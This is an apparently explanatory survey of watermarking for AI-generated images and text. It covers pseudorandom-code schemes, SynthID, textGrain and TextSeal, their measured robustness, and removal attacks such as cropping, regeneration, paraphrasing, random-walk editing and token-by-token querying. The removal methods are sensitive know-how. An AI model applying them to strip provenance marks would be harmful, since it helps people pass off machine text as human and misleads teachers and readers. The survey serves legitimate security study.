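This result is weaker evidence than the proof, because the network was a general image classifier and did not search for parity checks. A determined outsider who searched for them directly could detect a watermark that uses 3-position checks, as most of the experiments did. Gunn and colleagues recommend 7-position checks for secrecy and warn against using the tested version where undetectability is critical. They report that the detector still works with 7-position checks on unedited pictures, but most of the published robustness figures are for the 3-position version.

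Wang and colleagues found that the security of the image scheme stays below 46 bits for every check size from 3 to 7 if the provider publishes the encoding key. They also found that the key generator can produce weak keys, which make two positions of the codeword agree in every picture, apart from noise. By their formula, about 99% of keys are weak in this way when the checks have 3 positions and the message has 512 bits. They propose a revised key generator that makes weak keys much rarer, and they think image watermarks of this kind may still be practical.

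### Which edits erase the mark?

Most ordinary edits leave enough correct signs for detection. Francati and colleagues measured the share of wrong signs after various edits. This share included errors from inversion.

| Edit | Wrong signs |
|---|---|
| None | about 10% |
| Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again | 12% |
| Washing out the colours with a large uniform shift | 12% |
| Replacing a border with black | 17% |
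| Random colour shifts in every pixel | at most 23% |
| Noise, blur, or changes in contrast, hue or exposure | at most 26% |
| JPEG compression at 15% quality | 32% |
| WebP compression at similar quality | 34% |
| Slight crop, then enlargement to the original size | about 50% |

In Gunn and colleagues' tests, the detector still found the mark after compression, noise, blur and colour changes, even when they visibly damaged the picture. JPEG compression at 20% quality reduced detection from 100% to 94% and left the picture blurred. They also tried regeneration, in which another model adds noise to a picture and removes it again. No attack in their main comparison brought detection below 99% while keeping the FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, under 70. Their tests did not include cropping.

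Francati and colleagues cropped about 3% of the picture at each edge, and the result looked almost the same as the original. Detection failed in all of the more than 1,000 cases.

The crop does so much damage because it moves the picture's contents. Each position in the latent corresponds to a square of 8 × 8 pixels. After the enlargement, details near the edge have moved by almost two squares, so the detector compares many signs with the wrong part of the codeword. Replacing the border with black loses the same kind of information but leaves the rest in place, and causes far fewer errors. In an unedited picture, about 73% of the 3-position checks hold. In one cropped example with 48% of the signs wrong, the number of checks that hold is expected to exceed that of an unmarked picture by less than one, while chance alone shifts the count by about 63.

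A stronger code would not help with errors at this level. Francati and colleagues prove that no sound scheme can reliably survive independent changes to more than half of its bits. At exactly half, the signs the detector reads are random and independent of the codeword, so a sound detector has to reject them. But a crop is not independent noise, and a detector that tried many positions and scales might recover the alignment. It would need to invert the picture for each attempt, and each attempt would add a chance of a false alarm.

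### Marks added after generation

Watermarks without a proof of undetectability can survive much heavier cropping. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, retrained the decoder of an image generator so that every picture carries the same hidden signature. Their detector recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to 10% of their content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

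Google's SynthID-Image adds its watermark to the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that are trained together. The first makes a small change to the picture, and the second tries to detect that change after the picture has been randomly edited. Training rewards correct detection and limits how much the watermark changes the picture's appearance. Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

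Gowal and colleagues call this approach "inherently lossy" and rely on people to check that the loss is invisible. Team members compared the marked and unmarked versions side by side, and the team wanted them to pick out the marked one between 40% and 60% of the time. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for flaws. The team considered the mark invisible if raters found flaws about equally often in marked and unmarked pictures. These tests cover only what people can see, and a program might still detect the mark without the key. Black-and-white photographs, logos and pictures with smooth gradients were especially hard to mark invisibly.

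Google chose this method mainly for practical reasons. One detector can cover pictures from all its present and future models, whereas a mark in the noise depends on the model that made the picture. Google also expects to run the detector far more often than the generator, and detecting a mark in the noise requires reversing the diffusion process, which is slow. Gowal and colleagues add that marks in the noise may reduce variety, citing Gunn and colleagues, but that loss occurred with the older schemes, not the PRC mark.

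*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports an attack on nine watermarks, including marks added after generation, trained into the model and placed in the noise. The attacker had a public image model similar to the one that made the pictures, but no access to any detector and no knowledge of the scheme. After the attack, detectors recovered 53% of the message bits on average, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also removed SynthID-Image's mark in every test without visible damage. A faster version took half a second per picture.

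### Provable defences for marks in the noise

The PRC mark's undetectability does not prevent a targeted attack by someone who can estimate the latent. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, point out that the latent shows which signs are closest to flipping, so this attacker can do more damage with a small change than random noise would. When the change was about 6% of the latent's length, the attack flipped 12% of the signs and random noise flipped 2%.

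In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a change of this size, the attack removed the mark from 31% of pictures, and random noise removed it from 3%. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures, so the attack's true success rate could be from about 22% to 41%. The detector in these tests also had to recover a chosen message, which Gunn and colleagues found harder than detecting the mark alone. A detector that only counted 3-position checks should usually still find the mark despite this many errors, according to the estimate in the earlier table.

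As a defence, Lee and colleagues apply a secret rotation to the latent before generation, and the detector reverses it. Bell-curve noise looks the same after any rotation, so the mark stays undetectable, but the attacker no longer knows which directions flip a sign. They prove that an efficient attacker without access to the detector can do no better than adding random noise of the same size. The proof also requires that the detector accept every point close enough to a marked one. The rotation adds 1.1 seconds per picture, or about 8.5%, and needs a table of about one gigabyte.

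The October 2026 paper *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* shows that this defence fails if the attacker can query the detector. Batched access means that the attacker chooses all the queries before seeing any answers. With about 268 million queries, the attack recovered a close approximation of the secret rotation for a latent of 16,384 numbers. The experiment took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. At one query per second, that many queries would take eight and a half years, but an attacker could divide them among many accounts. Because the provider uses the same rotation for every picture, recovering it once exposes every picture.

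The paper's new scheme adds a second rotation that changes with every picture:

1. The generator draws a random number for the picture and encodes it with a PRC, which supplies half of the signs.
2. A pseudorandom function (PRF) of that number supplies the other half.
3. The random number also determines a one-time rotation, which the generator applies to the PRF half.
4. A secret long-term rotation then mixes the two halves.

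The detector undoes the long-term rotation, decodes the random number, undoes the one-time rotation, and then compares the second half with the PRF's output. The PRC carries the value that a Gaussian Shading detector would need to be given or find by trial and error.

The proof requires the PRC half to tolerate more errors than the PRF half, by about 3.7 percentage points for this latent size. Any undirected change large enough to spoil the PRC half will then almost certainly spoil the PRF half too, so the detector's answers reveal almost nothing about the long-term rotation.

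The theorem shows that an efficient attacker with batched access can do no better than random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's change. The factor is √2 because the attacker may still learn which directions belong to each half and put the whole change into one half. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over both halves, so it needs twice the energy, or √2 times the length, to have the same effect on one half. The paper proves that this factor cannot be improved for the scheme.

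In tests with 100 pictures on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector found the mark in 99% of pictures after JPEG compression at 75% quality and in 93% at 50% quality. It found the mark in 96% after strong noise, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range. The mark also survived regeneration at all three strengths tested. The targeted attack from 2025 did no better than random noise. At the largest change tested, each removed the mark from 8% of pictures.

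Both theorems measure an edit by how far it moves the latent, which can differ greatly from how much the picture appears to change. A slight crop alters the latent drastically while leaving the picture almost the same, so neither theorem rules out removing the watermark by cropping. The newer theorem also does not cover attackers who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. The paper outlines how such an attacker could probably recover the long-term rotation and leaves a defence to future work.

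## Why does undetectability not prevent removal?

Undetectability limits what someone without the key can learn from a text, but removing a watermark doesn't require learning anything. It only requires replacing the text with another good one whose wording doesn't depend on the key. A sound detector almost never flags such a text, because the guarantee against false alarms on honest writers' work also applies to it. In the keyed-half scheme, for example, anyone can remove the mark by replacing all 256 words with fresh coin flips, without knowing where the mark was or whether there was one.

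Secrecy does make removal less efficient. Someone trying to remove an undetectable mark cannot tell which words carry it or when it is gone, so they have to change more than necessary and guess when to stop. If they had worked out a green list, they could replace only the green words.

### Writing the text anew

Anyone with an unmarked model as good as the provider's can discard the marked answer and use that model's answer to the same prompt instead. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) proves a related impossibility theorem and concludes that a provider may as well use a simple mark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that the theorem assumes a remover who has unlimited computing time and can sample from the original, unmarked model.

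Most people have only a weaker model, such as one whose weights are free to download. Such a model may still write a good school essay, even if it trails the best ones in research mathematics. It can also paraphrase the marked answer, which is probably easier than writing it because the content is already there. Aaronson lists paraphrasing among the ways to remove a mark "with a little extra work". The provider's lead therefore protects only outputs that the weaker model can neither write nor rephrase well.

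Christ and colleagues found a removal method that needs no second model and works because the watermark is undetectable. The user asks the marked model for a single token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Each token is then the first in its response, and it has only about 100,000 possible values. If the key noticeably changed how often each value came first, an observer could detect the change by asking many times. In an undetectable scheme, the finished text must therefore have almost the same distribution as the original model's text, whatever the key, so a sound detector does not flag it.

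The method works only if the user can supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. Cohen and colleagues call this a natural assumption, since most current models depend only on the preceding tokens, but a provider could refuse such requests. The method also needs a separate request for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 requests. Aaronson's rule would resist this method, because the repetition that reveals his mark to an observer would also preserve the mark when a user requests one token at a time.

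### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker can remove a watermark without a model capable of writing the text. They call a watermark weak if it has to survive only a stated set of changes, such as edits to 5% of the words. A strong watermark has to survive any change an efficient attacker can make without noticeably lowering the text's quality. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the text answers the prompt, and the new text may differ in meaning from the original. In a talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak describes a student who does not care which essay the model writes as long as it gets an A.

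The theorem has three premises:

1. The remover can judge whether one text answers the prompt at least as well as another.
2. The remover can make small random changes, each of which has at least some fixed chance c of leaving the text no worse.
3. If the remover keeps making such changes and rejects those that lower the quality, the probabilities of the possible results eventually stop depending on the starting text.

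The third premise concerns a random walk that moves from one good text to another, making one acceptable change at each step. The walk must be able to reach every good text from every other without passing through a bad one, and it must not fall into a fixed cycle. Its mixing time is the number of steps it takes before the starting text has almost no effect on which text the walk has reached.

The toy model shows a walk that mixes well. Suppose all 2²⁵⁶ texts made of "river" and "lake" are equally good. At each step, the remover picks a position at random and chooses its word by a coin flip. Once every position has come up, which takes about 1,570 steps on average, nothing of the original remains. For walks in general, the mixing time is at most about

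1/(1 − g) × ln(1/(πδ)),

where g is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the table of step probabilities, π is the long-run probability of the least likely text, and δ is the remaining influence of the starting text. In the toy model g is 255/256 and π is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so for δ = 1% the formula gives about 47,000 steps. This is more than the walk needs, but a remover can simply continue for longer.

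Neither the changes nor the quality judgments use the key, so the text at the end of a long random walk is almost independent of the key. A detector with false-alarm rate f therefore flags this text with probability at most about f. The remover must try a number of changes proportional to the mixing time divided by c, but does not need to know which watermark the provider uses.

The main theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − f)/2, or 45% if f is 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem only assumes that the walk mixes among texts at least as good as a median response, and about half of all responses start below that level. If the walk also mixes among worse texts, the success rate approaches 1 − f, or 90%.

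Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help removers more than providers. Better models are better at judging and editing outputs, but they don't give providers more room to embed a watermark. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) points out that a remover can even use the provider's own model as the judge, because a yes-or-no answer contains too little randomness to carry a watermark.

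Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and a user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one answer in N satisfies. A model that could meet the condition would have no choice of answers left in which to hide a watermark. In November 2023, models could not meet even simple conditions of this kind.

### The 2023 tests

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news stories from Llama-2-7B. They tested two green-list schemes and the distortion-free scheme from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023). Wang and Shang say none of the three is undetectable, but the theorem also applies to undetectable marks. The attack used a much weaker model to propose changes and other models to evaluate them.

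The attack cut the average detection scores, measured in standard deviations above unmarked text, from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. The attacked texts averaged between −0.07 and −0.09 for quality on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative numbers mean that GPT-4 strongly preferred the original more often than the attacked version. The weaker model could not have written stories this good itself. When it tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked version in all 40 cases.

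The attack weakened the two green-list marks without erasing them. A score of 1.6 is too low to accuse anyone over a single text, but ten independent texts averaging 1.6 would together score about five standard deviations above chance. Zhang and colleagues expected longer walks to lower the scores further. They also acknowledged that their attack is inefficient because they designed it to work on any watermark.

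The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. It is consistent with guarantees that cover a limited number of edits, such as those pseudorandom codes provide, because a long walk exceeds any such limit. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect their mark in 35 tokens of text after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. But the same scheme had the lowest score after the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which made non-random edits that kept the text readable.

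### Do the premises hold?

The main reply to the theorem is experimental. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the theorem's premises on text from Llama-3.1-70B.

Harel-Canada and colleagues first checked whether models can judge quality, using 795 edited texts that people had compared with the originals. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77%, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives. Even small error rates matter over a long series of edits. A judge with a 1% chance of approving a harmful edit at each step would have a 63% chance of approving at least one over 100 steps. The researchers suggest that models learn mostly from polished writing and rarely see how criticism improves a draft. They also expected cheap reasoning models to make better judges, so the objection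 that judges are unreliable may weaken with time.

To test mixing, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them many times, and asked a model which answer the result came from. If this random walk had mixed, the model would have had to guess. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, even after walks of up to 1,000 word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document. Stronger models identified the correct answer in the remaining cases.

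This is good evidence that the walks did not mix, but removal does not require full mixing. An edited story can lose the word choices that carry the mark and still keep its plot, which makes it easy to trace to its source. In the same experiments, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. An attacker who could see the detector's score and stop at its lowest point would have succeeded 36% of the time.

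Human reviewers judged about 60% of the successful results worse than the originals, which reduced the average success rate to about 10%. These averages cover seven editing methods, some of which hardly worked, and a real attacker would choose the best one. After human review, the best method succeeded in 49%, 23% and 18% of cases against the three watermarks tested. Each estimate is based on at most 20 reviewed texts.

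The walk can also fail when small edits cannot turn one good text into another without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a prompt that asks for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good answers. Changing one into the other through small edits would produce an incoherent mixture of both along the way. In the toy model, suppose readers accept only texts that use the same word throughout. Then "river" 256 times and "lake" 256 times are both good, but changing one into the other a word at a time produces mixed texts that readers reject.

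Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark needs many good answers too, so their premises should hold wherever watermarking is possible. This is convincing when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, because neither a watermark nor a walk from one good answer to another is possible. But having many good answers does not guarantee that small edits connect them. The generator can produce any of these answers directly, while the remover has to get from one to another by editing. Larger edits make this easier but require a more capable editor, and an editor that can replace the whole text in one step is a model that can write it from scratch.

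Highly specific texts reduce the remover's choices. Someone who needs one particular legal argument cannot substitute another of the same quality, but they can usually accept different wording, and the wording often carries the mark. Longer texts take more work. In the toy model, doubling the text to 512 words raises the average number of steps from about 1,570 to 3,490. However, length did not protect the mark in the 2023 tests, where scores for unedited text kept rising beyond 400 tokens while scores after the attack levelled off.

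Running time is a practical obstacle to the generic attack. One of the document rewriters that Harel-Canada and colleagues used took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take almost six hours. Faster models would reduce this time, and a remover may need only a single paraphrase rather than a long walk.

### Marks on meaning

A provider could try to make a watermark survive paraphrasing by attaching it to the text's meaning instead of its words. One approach derives the green list from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the preceding text. Replacing "ill" with "sick" barely changes the embedding, so the detector still recovers nearly the same green list. Aaronson describes newer work that marks concepts instead of tokens. He says it seems to work, though "with no theoretical guarantees", and he hopes it will make removal much harder.

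Two of the three watermarks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested use meaning in this way. SIR, which bases its green list on embeddings, was the easiest of the three to remove. Adaptive, which in addition marks only the less predictable tokens, was the hardest. Using meaning is evidently not enough by itself to make a watermark hard to remove.

Meaning-based seeds also conflict with undetectability. A seed that survives paraphrasing has to give similar or identical numbers for texts with similar meanings, so an observer could ask for the same idea in many wordings and look for a repeated bias. The mark would need another source of fresh randomness to stay hidden.

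The impossibility theorem also covers watermarks embedded in a text's meaning, because the walk may change what the text says. These watermarks could still stop someone who wants to remove the watermark but keep the content, which is probably the more common case.

### Marks in the model's weights

Anyone who downloads a model can replace its sampler, which removes every text watermark described so far. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to put the watermark into the weights by training one model to imitate another that used a watermarked sampler. The new model learned to produce watermarked text but lost the ability after further training on ordinary text.

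*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark made by changing the model's weights directly. A normally distributed random number is added to the score that the model's last layer gives each token, and the list of these numbers is the key. The detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough to detect the watermark.

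Removing the mark provably takes a change to the weights nearly √n times as large as the change that added it, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, the ratio is about 100, ignoring constant factors. In tests, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to zero out of 100.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows little about the original weights beyond what the marked ones show. It does not cover an attacker who can train a good model of their own. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only the last-layer numbers that carry the mark. The mark favours the same tokens in every response, so an observer with the original model could detect it by counting them. The mark also does not stop anyone from paraphrasing the output with a different model.

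Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, criticise these assumptions. Their scheme draws a new set of random numbers for every token and hides a weak pattern in k entries of the vocabulary, where k is much smaller than √n. Under an established conjecture, no efficient algorithm can find the pattern from fewer than about k² sets. If k is 100, that is about 10,000 tokens, or ten responses of 1,000 tokens, ignoring smaller factors. The attacker may see the marked probabilities but not the key, so the provider cannot simply publish the code that draws the numbers.

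### Will most users bother?

Removable marks can still be useful if few people remove them. Zhang and colleagues recommend weak watermarks for keeping AI text out of training data and for low-stakes situations where attackers make little effort. Against disinformation, they think verifying who published something is often more important than verifying whether a model wrote it.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in an August 2026 post, which Aaronson endorses, that the extra effort of removing a watermark deters most cheating by ordinary users, and that deliberately removing one shows guilt. If a student rewrites the whole text in their own words, he counts that as a success for the watermark. His main evidence comes from Pangram, which detects AI writing by its style and needs no watermark. Anyone could keep revising a text until Pangram classified it as human, but he observes that almost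 nobody does and that people get caught.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who revise successfully are not caught and are therefore hard to count. Still, many students who use a model to save time will plausibly not spend much time hiding it. Mowshowitz worries most that the worst offenders will remove the mark and then cite the clean result in their defence.

The more people remove the mark, the less a clean result, where the detector finds no mark, tells us about who wrote a text. Suppose a model wrote 40 of 100 essays, and the detector finds every mark that is still there. If 10 of the 40 students who used the model removed the mark, 70 essays would pass, 10 of them machine-written. The chance that an essay came from the model would fall from 40% before the test to 14% after it passed. If the 100 texts came from a disinformation campaign instead, and its operators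 removed the mark from 36 of the 40 machine-written ones, 96 would pass and the chance would fall only to 37.5%.

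## How much paraphrasing and editing do text watermarks survive in tests?

The text watermarks now in use survive copying, and often survive light editing if the text is several hundred tokens long. They weaken quickly as more words change, and in recent tests a paraphrase by a language model removed nearly all of them. Most published figures come from companies that design watermarks, because outsiders can rarely run the detectors. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson is "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

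### OpenAI's tests of textGrain

OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector designed to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) about psychology. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

OpenAI also replaced some of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article from the newspaper China Science Daily, gives the results:

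| Words replaced | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

An editor could easily change 10% of the words in a 300-word text, or about 30 words, in one pass. If the editor changes 25%, the detector misses about five in six marked texts.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Li Xiang, the first author of the technical report on textGrain, told Fan that settings tuned on English cannot be applied directly to Chinese, so the rates may differ in other languages too. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for Claude and writes only that its mark "may persist through some editing".

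### Why a few changed words do so much damage

The detector recomputes the pseudorandom numbers for each token from the h tokens before it (the seed context). A position is usable only if its own token and all h tokens before it are still the ones the model wrote. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability d, the share of usable positions is

(1 − d)^(h+1).

With h = 4, a position is usable only if its token and the four before it all survive. That is true of 0.9⁵ = 59% of positions when d is 10%, and 0.75⁵ = 24% when d is 25%. In a 400-token text, replacing 40 tokens (d = 10%) makes about 164 positions unusable.

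A rough calculation can estimate the detection rate from the share of usable positions. If the detector's total score follows a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Marked text has to average 3.73 standard deviations above that average to pass the cut-off 92% of the time. If only 59% of positions are usable, the marked text's average falls to 0.59 × 3.73 = 2.20, just below the cut-off, and the detection rate falls to 45%. The table repeats this calculation for other seed lengths.

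| Seed tokens (h) | Usable, 10% replaced | Predicted detection | Usable, 25% replaced | Predicted detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 65% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 66% | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| 4 | 59% | 45% | 24% | 7% |
| OpenAI's measurement | | 66% | | 17% |

The measured rates are closest to the predictions for two or three seed tokens. This doesn't establish textGrain's actual seed length, because real edits differ in several ways from those the formula assumes.

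The spacing of the edits matters most. Suppose h is 4 and an editor replaces 10% of the tokens. If the editor changes every tenth token, half the positions stay usable, but if all the changes fall in one paragraph, nearly 90% do. At 25%, changing every fourth token leaves no usable positions, while rewriting one continuous quarter of the text leaves nearly 75%. Synonym programs also tend to replace nouns and verbs rather than words such as "of". The model usually had more alternatives for a noun or verb, so losing one probably removes more of the signal than losing an average token. A word may take up several tokens, so the share of changed words may differ from the share of changed tokens.

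Texts also differ in how much signal they carry. The bell-curve calculation predicts that the 80% detection rate at 200 tokens should rise to 98% at 400, but OpenAI measured 95%. Some texts evidently leave the model so little choice of words that doubling their length does not make the watermark detectable.

A shorter seed context limits the damage from each edit. *WeaveMark* (2026) presents a watermark with h = 2 that hides a short message in the text, and compares it with RSBH, a scheme with h = 1. WeaveMark recovered messages more reliably when synonyms replaced 10% or 20% of the words. At 30%, RSBH did better, with a match rate of 25.9% against WeaveMark's 19.7% for 12-bit messages in 200 tokens. The formula also favors RSBH at 30%, with a usable share of 49% against 34% for WeaveMark. But RSBH may also have done better because it changes the model's probabilities more strongly, which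 lowers the quality of the text.

With h = 0, the same green list applies at every position, so an edit affects only the token it changes. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) refers to a proof that each edit changes the score by a bounded amount, so evading detection in sufficiently varied text takes a number of edits proportional to the text's length. However, an outsider can find such a watermark by counting words.

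The undetectable scheme by Christ and colleagues is much more fragile. In the earlier example, its seed was the first 64 tokens of the response. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, the whole seed survives with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850. Even at 1%, it survives only 53% of the time.

A better detector could catch more edited text without any change to the watermark. The detector in OpenAI's technical report adds up one score per token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that when a fixed share of positions survives editing, this detector's rate of missed watermarks falls more slowly as texts get longer than it would with the best possible test. They construct a test that makes the rate fall as fast as possible, without needing to know how much of the text was edited. Their theorem applies to very long texts and gives no figure for 400 tokens.

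Synonym tests can also be crude. In an example from *RMCW* (2026), a program that replaced half the words turned "at the Mosul dam" into "atomic number 85 the Mosul dam", because At is the symbol for astatine, element 85. A detection rate after synonym replacement therefore measures how well the mark survives, but not whether the edited text is still usable.

### Unedited text and code

Editing does less harm to a watermark that starts out strong, so detection rates for unedited text matter too. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared several watermarks on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. They calibrated each detector to allow one false alarm in 1,000, using 10,000 unmarked answers scored under ten different keys. For general questions, they compared the watermarks at settings where repeated answers to the same question were equally varied across watermarks.

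| Watermark | 200-token answers | The same, with speculative decoding | 256 tokens of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | 39% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | 55% |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which speeds up the service. When the large model rejects a drafted token, it writes a replacement. Most schemes in this test marked the replacements under a second key, and the detector could not determine which key applied to each token. The last tokens of each round, where these replacements occur, made up about 37% of the text. TextSeal2 keeps the same keys throughout. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding raised its rate to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

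Code offers fewer choices for a watermark to influence than prose does, because a line often has only one sensible continuation. Code is also more repetitive. In long reasoning about programming problems, 34% of positions had a seed context that had already occurred, compared with 16% for general questions. The detector counts each combination of context and token only once, so repetition reduces the evidence.

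The comparison comes from Meta, which designed both TextSeal schemes. Meta also had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released its code, and OpenAI's settings may differ. OpenAI's lower detection rate is some evidence that they do. By the bell-curve calculation, its rate of 80% at 1% false alarms corresponds to about 53% at 0.1%, well below the 89% that Meta measured. But OpenAI also used a different model and subject matter, and any watermark is easier to detect in text from a model that makes more random choices.

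Other recent schemes have similar or higher reported detection rates. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports 91–95% detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a green-list watermark that lets an organisation check its own documents without showing them to the provider. Its detector found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts at a nominal false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and flagged only six of a million unmarked texts. VOW can reach these rates partly because, like other green-list schemes, it isn't designed to be undetectable.

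### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase breaks up the runs of words that the detector needs. In the earlier example of the committee's postponed vote, the longest phrases that survive are "two members" and "the vote". If each word is one token, a detector with h = 1 can still use two positions, and a detector with h = 2 or more can use none.

Sander and colleagues found that paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark they tried, including TextSeal2, which had held up as well as textGrain when they replaced random words. Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme they tested, so a high detection rate before editing evidently doesn't mean a watermark will survive paraphrasing. They conclude that organisations can rely on such marks only for "relatively intact content".

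Paraphrasing also harms the text less than automatic synonym replacement does. For example, *RMCW* includes a paraphrase of the passage about the Mosul dam that reads like an ordinary news report.

Watermarks that depend partly on meaning do better. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) combines SynthID-Text with SIR, the meaning-based watermark that was easiest to remove in the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues. Across four kinds of change, including paraphrase, the combination raised the average F1 score by a modest 11.1% over SynthID-Text alone.

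Translation replaces every word, leaving almost nothing to carry a mark placed on individual tokens. Rijo reports that textGrain's signal mostly disappears in translation. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests DEW, a scheme that ties the mark to meaning. DEW was the strongest of the methods compared after German and French translation, whether the detectors were calibrated on unmarked model output or on human writing. It generally survived replaced words better than deleted ones. A language model chose the replacements by filling each gap with its most likely word, which was not always a synonym.

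Older results were more encouraging. In 2023, researchers asked people to rewrite text that carried a green-list watermark. Even after strong paraphrasing, the researchers could detect the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, because people had left enough short phrases intact.

The newer tests mostly use shorter texts, which explains part of why they seem to contradict this finding. The signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number. A score that reaches the 2023 cut-off of 4.3 standard deviations at 800 tokens would therefore average only about 2.1 at 200 tokens, too low even for a detector that allows 1% false alarms. But since 2023, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted marks that preserve the model's probabilities on average, which usually gives the detector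 less to find than a strong green list. Current models can also paraphrase a long document in seconds, and they probably leave fewer of the original phrases in place than a tired human editor would.

### Provably undetectable marks remain untested

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have measured how well a provably undetectable watermark survives editing in text from a current model. The closest attempt is the DeepSeek experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, in which the original detector failed to detect the watermark even in unedited text of reasonable quality.

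The theorems for pseudorandom codes do not cover ordinary answers, so it is an open question whether an undetectable watermark in a 400-token answer could match even textGrain's 66% after a 10% change.

### Text by more than one author

People often mix a model's text with their own. Suppose someone copies 200 marked tokens into a document and adds 200 of their own. The added tokens carry no signal but add random variation to the score. The bell-curve calculation puts textGrain's detection rate at about 47%, down from 80% for the marked part alone. With 800 added tokens, the rate falls to 18%.

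A detector can counter this by testing sections of the document separately. TextSeal2's detector tries overlapping windows of several lengths and uses a stricter cut-off to account for the number of windows. A 1,000-token document with a shortest window of 50 tokens has about 80 windows, so the false-alarm rate for each can be at most one in 8,000. If one window lines up with the 200 marked tokens, the detection rate rises from 18% to about 31%.

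Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also covers text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. A detector could then attribute an email to a machine even though every idea in it came from the person who wrote it.

When a model edits a person's writing, how often the detector flags the result depends on how much the model changes. A copied sentence is almost fully predictable, so it carries almost no mark. If the model copies 95% of a 400-token text and chooses the other 20 tokens freely, a mark as strong as textGrain's would make the detector flag the text barely more often than unmarked text. If the model rewrites most sentences to improve the style, the mark will be much stronger, even though the ideas are still the person's own.

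A positive result therefore cannot show how much of a text a person wrote. Li made the same point to Fan, but said a watermark can serve as a lead in tracing a text's origin.

### How much does a positive result prove?

The probability that a flagged text is marked depends on how common marked texts are among those the detector checks. Suppose one text in ten is marked and the detector has OpenAI's rates for 200-token passages, 80% detection and 1% false alarms. Of 1,000 texts, 100 are marked, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked texts, so the probability that a flagged text is marked is 80/89, or about 90%.

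If only one text in a hundred carries the mark, then out of 10,000 texts the detector flags 80 of the 100 marked ones and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones. The probability that a flagged text is marked falls to 80/179, or about 45%.

| Detection rate | False alarms | One text in 10 marked | One text in 100 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 17%, as after 25% synonym replacement | 1% | 65% | 15% |
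| 53%, the estimate for a stricter cut-off | 0.1% | 98% | 84% |

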